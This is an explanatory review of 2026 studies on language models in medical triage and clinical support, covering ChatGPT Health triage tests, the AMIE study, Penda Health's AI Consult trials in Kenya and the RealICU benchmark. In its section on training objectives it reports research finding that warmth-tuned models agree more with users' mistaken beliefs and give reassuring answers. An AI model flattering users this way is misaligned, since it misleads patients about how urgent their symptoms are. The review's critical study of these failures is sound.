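OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent test of its safety. Physicians wrote 60 scenarios, and the researchers tested each under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health handled stroke and severe allergic reactions well, but overall its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

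Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the released data and found that the 52% comes from only four scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Across the 16 conditions, these produced 64 responses, of which 33 were not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 28 of the 32 asthma responses (88%) but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses (16%). A physician who reviewed the cases for the paper also disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

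The original test required the answer to be a single letter, representing one of four levels of urgency, and prohibited clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same scenarios to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. They did not test ChatGPT Health, but its overall accuracy on the basic version of the 60 scenarios was 80.0%, close to the six models' 81.8%. The table shows how often the models' advice was not urgent enough in the four emergency scenarios.

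| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 20.8% |

In the rewritten free-text format, the advice in every answer that counted as a failure was to see a doctor soon, never to wait longer than 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free-text answers into letters, and they usually scored this answer as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 scenarios, escalation depended on something the patient still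 had to check or report in 60% of the free-text answers, and 37% included a question.

So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would lead a patient with an emergency to stay home. The product may still be unsafe. When the asthma scenario gave only symptoms, the six models usually recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in every format, and nobody measured what patients would do after reading a conditional answer. Pulse reports that OpenAI said the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. That is a fair objection to a test of single messages, but OpenAI could respond better with data on real conversations.

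### Histories with gaps or false information

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) examined more directly what happens when nobody asks the important question. They simulated 1,000 consultations about headache or facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses. A complete consultation covered 40 features of the illness, and the shortest covered eight. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, read the transcripts and gave a diagnosis and advice.

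GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time when it was given complete histories. When the histories were short, it was only slightly more cautious about ordering tests, and its advice on urgency was much less safe.

| GPT-5.2 | Complete history | 20% of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Answered that it could not yet decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 |
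| Emergencies given routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% |

The corresponding rates of unsafe advice from GPT-5-mini were 9.3% and 54.8%. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice in 23.5% of emergencies in women and 7.3% of those in men, whereas the ChatGPT Health test found no significant effect of gender.

Auger and Scott say clinicians do the opposite, asking for more information or becoming more cautious when they have little to go on. But the models were given a finished transcript and could not ask for more. The question about urgency offered four levels of care and no way to defer, although the questions about tests let a model answer that it could not decide. The last row of the table covers only patients with an emergency, apparently just over 40 at each level of completeness, so a model that sent everyone to hospital would have scored perfectly on that row. Because the 33 diagnoses were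 equally common, emergencies made up a far larger share of the cases than they do among real people with headaches. Some of the apparent recklessness may therefore reflect a reasonable estimate of how rare these emergencies are.

In some cases of subarachnoid haemorrhage, the patient would normally need a lumbar puncture, which samples the fluid around the spinal cord. When a transcript contained 40% of the history or less, both models advised against the procedure every time, even when they had listed haemorrhage as a possibility. Doctors usually scan the head first, so some of these answers may have meant "not yet". Still, if a model lists haemorrhage as a possibility and the transcript doesn't include when the pain started, the model should report that it has too little information to decide.

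Models also often reason from false details that a clinician would question, as the earlier experiments with invented laboratory values and diseases showed. Sivanathan and colleagues report that, on a larger test of 10,932 questions, a plausible falsehood lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%, and that models were most easily misled when the falsehood was in authoritative clinical prose. Patients seldom write like that, but they do offer their own explanations, such as stress. Epocrates reports that playing down the symptoms in the ChatGPT Health test multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. If the advice would otherwise have been not urgent enough in 10% of cases, that increase in the odds would raise the share to about 57%.

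### AMIE and an autonomous primary care system

The best evidence from real patients comes from a study of AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 patients of a Boston clinic who had booked urgent care appointments. AMIE runs on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. Its instructions make it keep a running summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, which it uses to choose its next question. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and their clinician received the transcript.

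For the 98 patients who went on to see the clinician, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', and their ratings of the treatment plans' safety did not differ significantly. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had AMIE's list available before they made their own diagnoses, although some did not read it, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent.

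A doctor watched every conversation in the study and never had to stop one. But clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the study provides very little evidence about missed emergencies. It also excluded people who had more than one main complaint, mental health problems or a known pregnancy, people whose primary language was not English, and people who had only a phone. Two patients had to leave the study because they wanted help with something other than the complaint on file, one with pregnancy and the other with mental health, and a triage system open to the public would have to deal with both.

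In one case, a supervising doctor also asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, a doctor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Even without such help, no stops in 100 conversations would be compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared a system that can see and hear with primary care physicians. The physicians did as well or better in every area, and some of the largest gaps were in taking a thorough medical history and checking what the patient had understood. So AMIE's result also doesn't mean that current systems take histories as well as physicians do.

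Sivanathan and colleagues report that the leading diagnosis of an autonomous primary care system matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. This figure covers only encounters that concerned a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis and in which the system's confidence passed a set threshold. Agreement was 87.0% among encounters below the threshold. The threshold excluded 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the right one.

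This filter passes uncertain cases to a clinician, as a careful system should, although Sivanathan and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the evidence. However, it measures confidence in the most likely diagnosis, and a system can have that confidence without having ruled out the dangerous ones. In the headache example, a system could be 96.5% sure that a patient with sudden pain did not have a haemorrhage and should still send that patient to hospital. A clinician's review would catch some of the resulting mistakes, though in a Kenyan study clinicians often followed a model's harmful advice.

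### Is the training objective to blame?

Sivanathan and colleagues argued in July 2026 that these failures come from how developers train language models. Learning to predict text does not teach a model to consider what a patient has left out, and tuning it towards answers people prefer favours agreeable, reassuring replies. Neither stage teaches the model that a missed haemorrhage is far worse than an unnecessary scan. Eight of the 13 authors list an affiliation with Atman Labs, a company in the field, yet the paper declares no conflict of interest.

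The first part of the argument is weak. Training on text rewards accurate probabilities, so a model that gives haemorrhage a 3% chance when the true figure is 3% scores better than one that leaves it out. The decision rule needs only that probability and how much worse it is to miss a haemorrhage than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily, and an ordinary program could apply it. Textbooks and patient leaflets also reflect this difference in harm, since they tell people with a sudden severe headache to go to hospital at once. A model that continued such text accurately would give the same advice.

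The training objective alone does not seem to explain the failures, because models trained in broadly the same way performed differently on the same case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models an asthma case they had written, 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in only four runs when it had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time in both formats. In a separate experiment on the 60 published scenarios, telling GPT-5.3 Instant to consider how serious a condition was separately from how soon the patient needed care raised its accuracy to 90%, from between 74% and 87% in the other formats. That was a single run, but a change of instructions could not have had this effect if training had made the failures unavoidable.

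The errors also go in both directions. ChatGPT Health correctly identified only 35% of non-urgent cases, and language models order too many tests when they work from written notes. A model that always favoured the harmless explanation would not make these errors. A peer reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, 2026) suggested instead that the model drifts towards the middle of the scale because of the mix of cases in its training data. That would explain the errors at both ends, but nobody appears to have tested it.

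The argument about preference tuning is more convincing, because the people who rate the answers never learn whether the patient had a haemorrhage. Sivanathan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which tuning models to be warmer made them err more often and agree more with users' mistaken beliefs, especially when the user was distressed. This kind of training could well make a chatbot too likely to agree that a headache is only stress.

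Developers can change what they reward in training. *ResidencyRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning in simulated clinical settings. Its automatic grader for telehealth conversations bases a third of the score on how the model manages the patient, weighting urgency twice as heavily as treatment, and gives separate credit for taking a thorough history. If such training makes triage safer, Sivanathan and colleagues will have been partly right about the cause, but the safer system will still be a language model.

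Getting a probability that the cost rule can use is harder. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that they failed to treat as emergencies. A language model could instead conduct the interview and pass the answers to a separate risk model, whose probabilities researchers have checked against earlier patients' outcomes. The risk model would still depend on the interview to bring out the important symptoms.

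Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it decides. Sivanathan and colleagues want scoring that penalises missed emergencies heavily but also counts needless referrals. To find out how much of the problem comes from the training objective, researchers could run the same model through such a test with and without instructions that state how serious each kind of error is, and again after training it on missed emergencies.

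## A language model assistant in Kenyan primary care

Most studies of language models in medicine measure only the quality of the advice. In Kenya, researchers also followed patients to learn whether they recovered more often when a language model had checked their clinician's work. The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers provide most of the care there, and they diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a year of supervised internship. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one clinical officer's team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult.

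### How AI Consult works

Penda first built fixed decision trees into its record system for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that these trees, together with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the trees covered only a small part of the problems patients come in with.

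In February 2024, Penda added a button that sent the data from the current visit to one of OpenAI's language models and returned written advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found from the system's logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mostly pressed the button for difficult or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. Overconfident clinicians would therefore get no help with the cases they misjudged.

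The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinical officer fills in the field for the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medication and moves on, the record system sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt also contains a summary of guidelines and examples of how to grade problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can leave the plan unchanged even after a red alert. The tool can't prescribe, place orders or make referrals by itself.

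Penda had to experiment with the timing of the check and the thresholds for alerts. It first ran the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed how officers took notes too drastically, so Penda relaxed that threshold but still gave red alerts for missing vital signs.

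### Harmful and helpful advice

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to request the model's guidance. The guidance fully or mostly matched local guidelines in 99% of visits. In 3.4% of visits, the model invented or misread something. For example, it expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

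The reviewers judged that the advice in 115 visits (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. They rated 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. The harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes for 67 of these visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's quality team checked the follow-up records and found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

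Clinicians' own first notes raised safety concerns far more often, in 547 visits (37%). In 118 visits (8.0% of all visits), the clinician changed the notes in line with the advice, which reduced an existing risk. The body of the paper counts 67 of these risks as fully removed and 51 as partly removed, but the abstract describes all 118 as fully removed. By simple count, the tool reduced a risk nearly twice as often as its harmful advice reached the notes.

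Agweyu and colleagues put more weight on the finding that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115) but only 22% of the beneficial advice (apparently 118 of the 547 visits with an initial concern). They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance, which may be too harsh on the clinicians. In an audit of the major concerns, most involved an omission by the model, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing after such advice leaves the harmful item in the final notes and appears to have followed the model, while one who changes nothing after good advice appears to have ignored it. Clinicians made no change in 62% of visits, so this tendency to leave things unchanged could explain a good part of the gap.

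The 7.8% figure depends heavily on who is judging. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and most records had only one reviewer. Penda's staff had earlier audited 100 visits and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of advice were harmful by their standard too, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.922¹⁰⁰), so the two groups probably judged harm by different standards. Clinicians' ratings don't settle the matter either. They gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the answers they rated, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful recommendation in one visit out of 13.

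Researchers can test reliance more cleanly when they know in advance which answers are wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 paired decisions. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were incorrect. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when it was wrong.

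### Getting clinicians to respond

In early 2025, Penda gave the second version of the tool to half of its clinicians, chosen by a method equivalent to randomisation. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits over 11 weeks and had physicians rate the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without telling the physicians which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

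During the first month, the tool had reduced treatment errors by only about 4%. Clinicians often acknowledged red alerts without acting on them. The tool also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, recording the alerts they would have seen, so Penda could compare the two groups. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

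Two deaths during the rollout show why it matters whether clinicians see and act on the tool's alerts. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet display reliably. In the group without access, where the tool ran but clinicians could not see its output, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which it had flagged that the patient's heart and lungs needed a closer examination.

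Raters found treatment errors even in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, compared with 54% of those that ended with a yellow alert and 68% of those that ended with a red one.

The fall in errors may also partly reflect more complete notes. The raters saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examined a patient just as before but wrote down more would have scored better. A trial that measured patient outcomes could avoid this problem.

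### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran such a trial from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51) and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the clinician was in.

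Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool. Adjusting for clinic and clinical officer changes the ratio to 0.77, in the tool's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show a difference.

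The two ratios can differ because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of the trial's patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have higher failure rates regardless of who treats the patient, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse.

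| | Patients with tool | Failures | Patients without tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 400 | 16 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) |
| Both | 1,400 | 33 (2.4%) | 1,400 | 26 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, yet the combined failure rate is higher with it. This is confounding again, but here it came from the chance allocation of a limited number of officers, not from doctors' choices. The trial's adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures can't dominate the result.

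The adjusted ratio is the better guide, but either figure alone could easily mislead readers. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the crude rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in failures. Both say that the difference was not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the model used to produce those estimates pulls each clinic's figure towards the average across all clinics.

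### What the trial can exclude

The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, as does a substantial increase in failures, but a modest benefit remains quite possible.

The trial provides much less information about serious harm. Only 31 patients in the main analysis were hospitalized or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds could be 70% lower with the tool or nearly twice as high. With about three such events per 1,000 patients, a modest effect would change the count by only a handful even in a trial of this size. Simulations based on the early results indicated that detecting a modest effect would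 take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. They call the tool "safe" in the abstract, but in the discussion section they warn against treating the lack of an observed difference as evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

### Better notes and ignored alerts

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds were 1.74 times as high for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.68 times for a comprehensive note and 1.71 times for an appropriate treatment plan. There was no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

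Reviewers then examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Even if all 195 cases of full adherence were among the unjustified responses, the other 521 came from officers who followed the advice only partly or not at all. Officers in this trial therefore ignored good advice, at least in part, far more often than they could have followed bad advice.

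Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial, so the result is a fair test of the tool in ordinary use. However, coaching in the earlier rollout had reduced the share of unresolved red alerts by about half. A better model would not help much if officers also left its alerts unresolved.

### Why better decisions did not show up as better outcomes

Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, notes in the University of Birmingham release that many common conditions clear up by themselves. Sixty percent of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and about 98% of all patients had no treatment failure, with or without the tool.

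The earlier study's figures show that any effect on treatment failures is likely to be small. Korom and colleagues report a 12.7% relative reduction in treatment errors, or one fewer error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. In the trial, though, only 2.0% of patients without the tool had a treatment failure. Most errors, as the raters defined them, evidently did not lead to a failure within two weeks.

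Suppose every failure came from a treatment error and the errors the tool prevents are as dangerous as the rest. Preventing about an eighth of the errors would then lower the failure rate by about an eighth, from 20 to 17.5 per 1,000. Detecting that change would take nearly 140,000 patients, using the trial's standard of 80% power and its allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000. The effect could be larger if the tool mostly prevents the most dangerous errors, as the red alerts are meant to do.

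Some of the control group had probably learned from the tool already. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended, and all the clinics had been using the first version since 2024. During the rollout, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Any officers who carried what they had learned into the control group would have made the two groups more alike. Penda's standards were also already fairly high, which left less to improve than in a poorly equipped clinic.

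The outcome measures also have flaws. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Some people may be more satisfied when they leave with a drug. A tool that persuades clinicians to withhold unnecessary antibiotics could therefore make some patients more likely to seek care elsewhere, even though their care had improved.

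Two weeks can also be too short for a real benefit to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home, the cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success unless someone had discovered the defect in that time.

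### Other trials

Other recent trials have mostly measured what clinicians decide. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five simulated cases with or without GPT-4. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on a diagnosis (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). In specialist medicine, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues studied the diagnosis of kidney disease (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026), and O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues compared care assisted by Google's AMIE with usual care for patients with complex heart conditions (*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 2026). These designs need far fewer participants than the Penda trial because every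 case yields a score, whereas only about one patient in 50 at Penda had a treatment failure.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then assessed both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Because the physician had examined the patient, the assessment did not rely only on written notes, which was the main weakness of the note reviews at Penda, but the study still does not show whether patients were better off a month later.

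### Long-term treatment

We can learn little from this evidence about diseases that clinicians have to control over months or years, such as high blood pressure. An officer chooses a drug and a dose, measures the patient's blood pressure again some weeks later, and adjusts the dose based on the patient's response. The Penda trial recorded whether officers diagnosed high blood pressure and started treatment, but not whether patients' blood pressure fell. It also excluded planned wellness visits, and only 1.5% of its patients were over 55.

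AI Consult checks the notes from one visit against guidelines and general medical knowledge, which is often enough to catch a missing test or an unsuitable antibiotic. It was not built for decisions that depend on how quickly a particular patient clears a drug or how far a given dose will lower that patient's blood pressure, and it does not estimate either. A larger trial with the same 14-day outcome would measure the effect on acute care more precisely, but it would still be a poor test of whether a language model can help adjust a dose or control a chronic disease.

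## Following an intensive care patient over time

Intensive care staff measure a patient continually for days or weeks. An explanation that fits the early measurements may be wrong two days later, and each treatment changes what later measurements mean. For example, a normal blood pressure is reassuring in an untreated patient, but a patient on a high dose of a drug that raises blood pressure may have the same reading while their circulation is failing. A system advising on these patients has to keep updating its assessment. A model that does very well on single written cases may not be able to do this.

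### The RealICU benchmark

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models follow a patient over time, using 94 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The study divides each stay into half-hour windows and uses 930 of them, mostly from busy periods. At each window, the model receives only the record up to that time. It has to judge whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating, list the acute problems, and recommend up to five actions for the next hour. The fourth task concerns red flags, which are actions that a reasonable clinician might consider but that would be dangerous for this patient.

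Five senior intensive care physicians wrote the reference answers, and at least two of them labelled each window. Unlike the models, they had read the record of the whole stay, including what happened after the window.

Many earlier benchmarks treat what clinicians did as the right answer. Shen and colleagues object that clinicians act on incomplete information and that the best action often becomes clear only later. Physicians in their study rated 2,196 recorded actions and judged 72.45% to be best practice, 22.36% acceptable and 5.19% potentially harmful. One window in ten contained at least one potentially harmful action. A benchmark that used the record as its answer key would reward a model for repeating these potentially harmful actions.

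Shen and colleagues measure safety with what they call the harmful recommendation rate. For each stay, they calculate the share of a model's recommendations that match one of the physicians' red flags, then average this share over all stays.

### Results by model and memory design

Three models each received the record in four forms: the whole record so far, the current half hour only, the current half hour plus five earlier windows retrieved by a search, or the memory of a system called ICU-Evo.

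ICU-Evo's memory has five parts. Every half hour, an ordinary program updates the recent raw events and the trends in vital signs. Every six hours, an LLM adds to a log of critical events and a running summary of the stay. It also proposes hypotheses about how this patient differs from a typical one, with evidence for and against each. The model then answers from this memory.

| Model | Input | Status correct | Acute problems found | Useful actions found | Harmful recommendations |
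|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole record | 29.8% | 30.8% | 15.2% | 13.7% |
| | Current half hour | 31.5% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 15.1% |
| | Retrieved windows | 40.2% | 34.2% | 31.3% | 21.6% |
| | ICU-Evo | 45.9% | 52.6% | 53.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole record | 29.4% | 34.8% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| | Current half hour | 23.3% | 29.3% | 28.1% | 16.5% |
| | Retrieved windows | 28.8% | 34.9% | 39.8% | 23.4% |
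| | ICU-Evo | 31.2% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Whole record | 22.5% | 22.6% | 22.2% | 11.7% |
| | Current half hour | 15.2% | 12.6% | 24.2% | 8.0% |
| | Retrieved windows | 31.5% | 21.1% | 32.4% | 9.5% |
| | ICU-Evo | 25.3% | 36.2% | 35.7% | 11.7% |

All three models found more of the acute problems with ICU-Evo than with any other method. Much of this gain comes from having a summary. Gemini found 25.8% of the problems without one, 45.2% when it received the current half hour and a running summary of the stay, and 52.6% with ICU-Evo. Supplying the whole record did not produce the same gain, and Gemini found fewer useful actions with it than with the current half hour alone.

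The best accuracy on the patient's status was 45.9%. A program that always answered "stable" would have scored 63%, because the physicians gave that label to 63% of the windows. It would never detect a change, so Shen and colleagues also report a macro-F1 score. For each label, F1 combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the three labels. Always answering "stable" scores 0.26. With ICU-Evo, Gemini scored 0.365 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.264, so only Gemini did clearly better than the constant answer. The prompt also let models answer that the data were insufficient, which matched none of the reference labels. That may explain why Qwen sometimes did worse than random guessing.

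Language models also score low outside intensive care. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models manage real hospital admissions stage by stage, gathering information before committing to drugs, procedures and diagnoses. The best model reached an F1 of 0.31 on its decisions.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the models have enough medical knowledge but are poor at putting evidence together over time. They point out that Gemini agreed almost perfectly with the physicians on patient status (an F1 of 0.987) when it could read the entire stay. But that record includes later events, and a reader who knows that the patient's blood pressure collapsed an hour later can easily tell that the patient was deteriorating, even if the earlier record shows no sign of it. The paper gives no scores for physicians who answered without knowing what came next, so it is unclear how much of the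 gap better reasoning could close.

### Useful and harmful recommendations

ICU-Evo appears to find more useful actions but also to recommend more harmful ones. GPT-5.4 found 53.4% of the useful actions with ICU-Evo, compared with 39.8% with retrieved windows, but its harmful recommendation rate rose from 23.4% to 47.3%. According to Shen and colleagues, models tend to recognise part of a syndrome and recommend the full standard treatment before ruling out reasons to withhold it.

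One example is a 55-year-old woman on her eighth day in intensive care after bleeding around the brain. The pressure inside her skull kept spiking, and ICU-Evo had stored a hypothesis that she would need early, aggressive treatment with solutions that draw water out of the brain. It recommended mannitol or concentrated saline, but her blood sodium was already dangerously high, at 155 mEq/L, and the physicians had ruled out further routine doses. ICU-Evo's trend memory held no sodium readings that could have counted against the hypothesis.

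The problem is real, but the 47.3% cannot be right if the paper's breakdown by disease is correct. Five disease groups make up 82% of the stays, and GPT-5.4's rate with ICU-Evo was between 10% and 18% in each. Even if every recommendation in the remaining stays had matched a red flag, the overall rate would be only about 30%. Shen and colleagues also sorted 394 harmful recommendations by type. If these were 47.3% of the total, the system made only about 830 recommendations in 930 windows, although it could make up to five in each.

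Gemini's 30.0% fails the same test. Removing any one of the five parts of ICU-Evo's memory also brought Gemini's rate below 10%, which would be unlikely if 30.0% were correct. Its figure for useful actions is also doubtful, because it is identical to GPT-5.4's, while Gemini's results by disease average only about 34%, not much better than with retrieved windows.

The trade-off appears much smaller in the disease groups. Averaged over them, Gemini's rate of harmful recommendations rose from about 8% with retrieved windows to 10% with ICU-Evo, and GPT-5.4's rose from 13% to 14%. On the benchmark's larger set of 11,862 windows, which Gemini labelled with access to the whole stay, GPT-5.4's rate was slightly lower with ICU-Evo (9.0%) than with retrieved windows (9.6%), but Qwen's rose from 22.5% to 29.2%. Even a rate of 10% is too high for unsupervised use, because a system that makes five recommendations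 every half hour would propose something harmful about once an hour.

The automatic scoring makes these low rates hard to measure. A program turns each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counts two phrases as a match if their lists are similar enough. Shen and colleagues checked the program on 100 pairs of phrases that one specialist had labelled, and it made no false matches among the 50 pairs that differed in meaning. With so few pairs, the true rate of false matches could be as high as about 6%, which is not far below the rates the program is used to measure.

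### Anchoring on early interpretations

Anchoring means giving an early interpretation too much weight when new evidence arrives. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with a patient whose heart defect let blood bypass the lungs, so an oxygen saturation of 85–93% was normal for them. Earlier in the stay, saturation had fallen to 77% on pure oxygen, and ICU-Evo stored the hypothesis that the patient had low oxygen that standard treatment would not correct. By the fourth day the patient was stable, and the record for the current half hour showed little besides a drink of water and a body weight. ICU-Evo still recommended continuing oxygen with a target of 88–92%, a recommendation the benchmark counted as harmful.

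It is a poor example. The program matched ICU-Evo's oxygen advice to the physicians' red flag against raising saturation above 95%, but the advice set a target within the patient's normal range and warned against too much oxygen. The physicians did disagree with the advice, because they wanted oxygen only if saturation fell below 85% or symptoms appeared. The reference actions for this window were drinking water and recording weight, so ICU-Evo's advice to reduce the drug that was removing fluid counted as a miss, even though the physicians had listed low blood pressure among the patient's problems.

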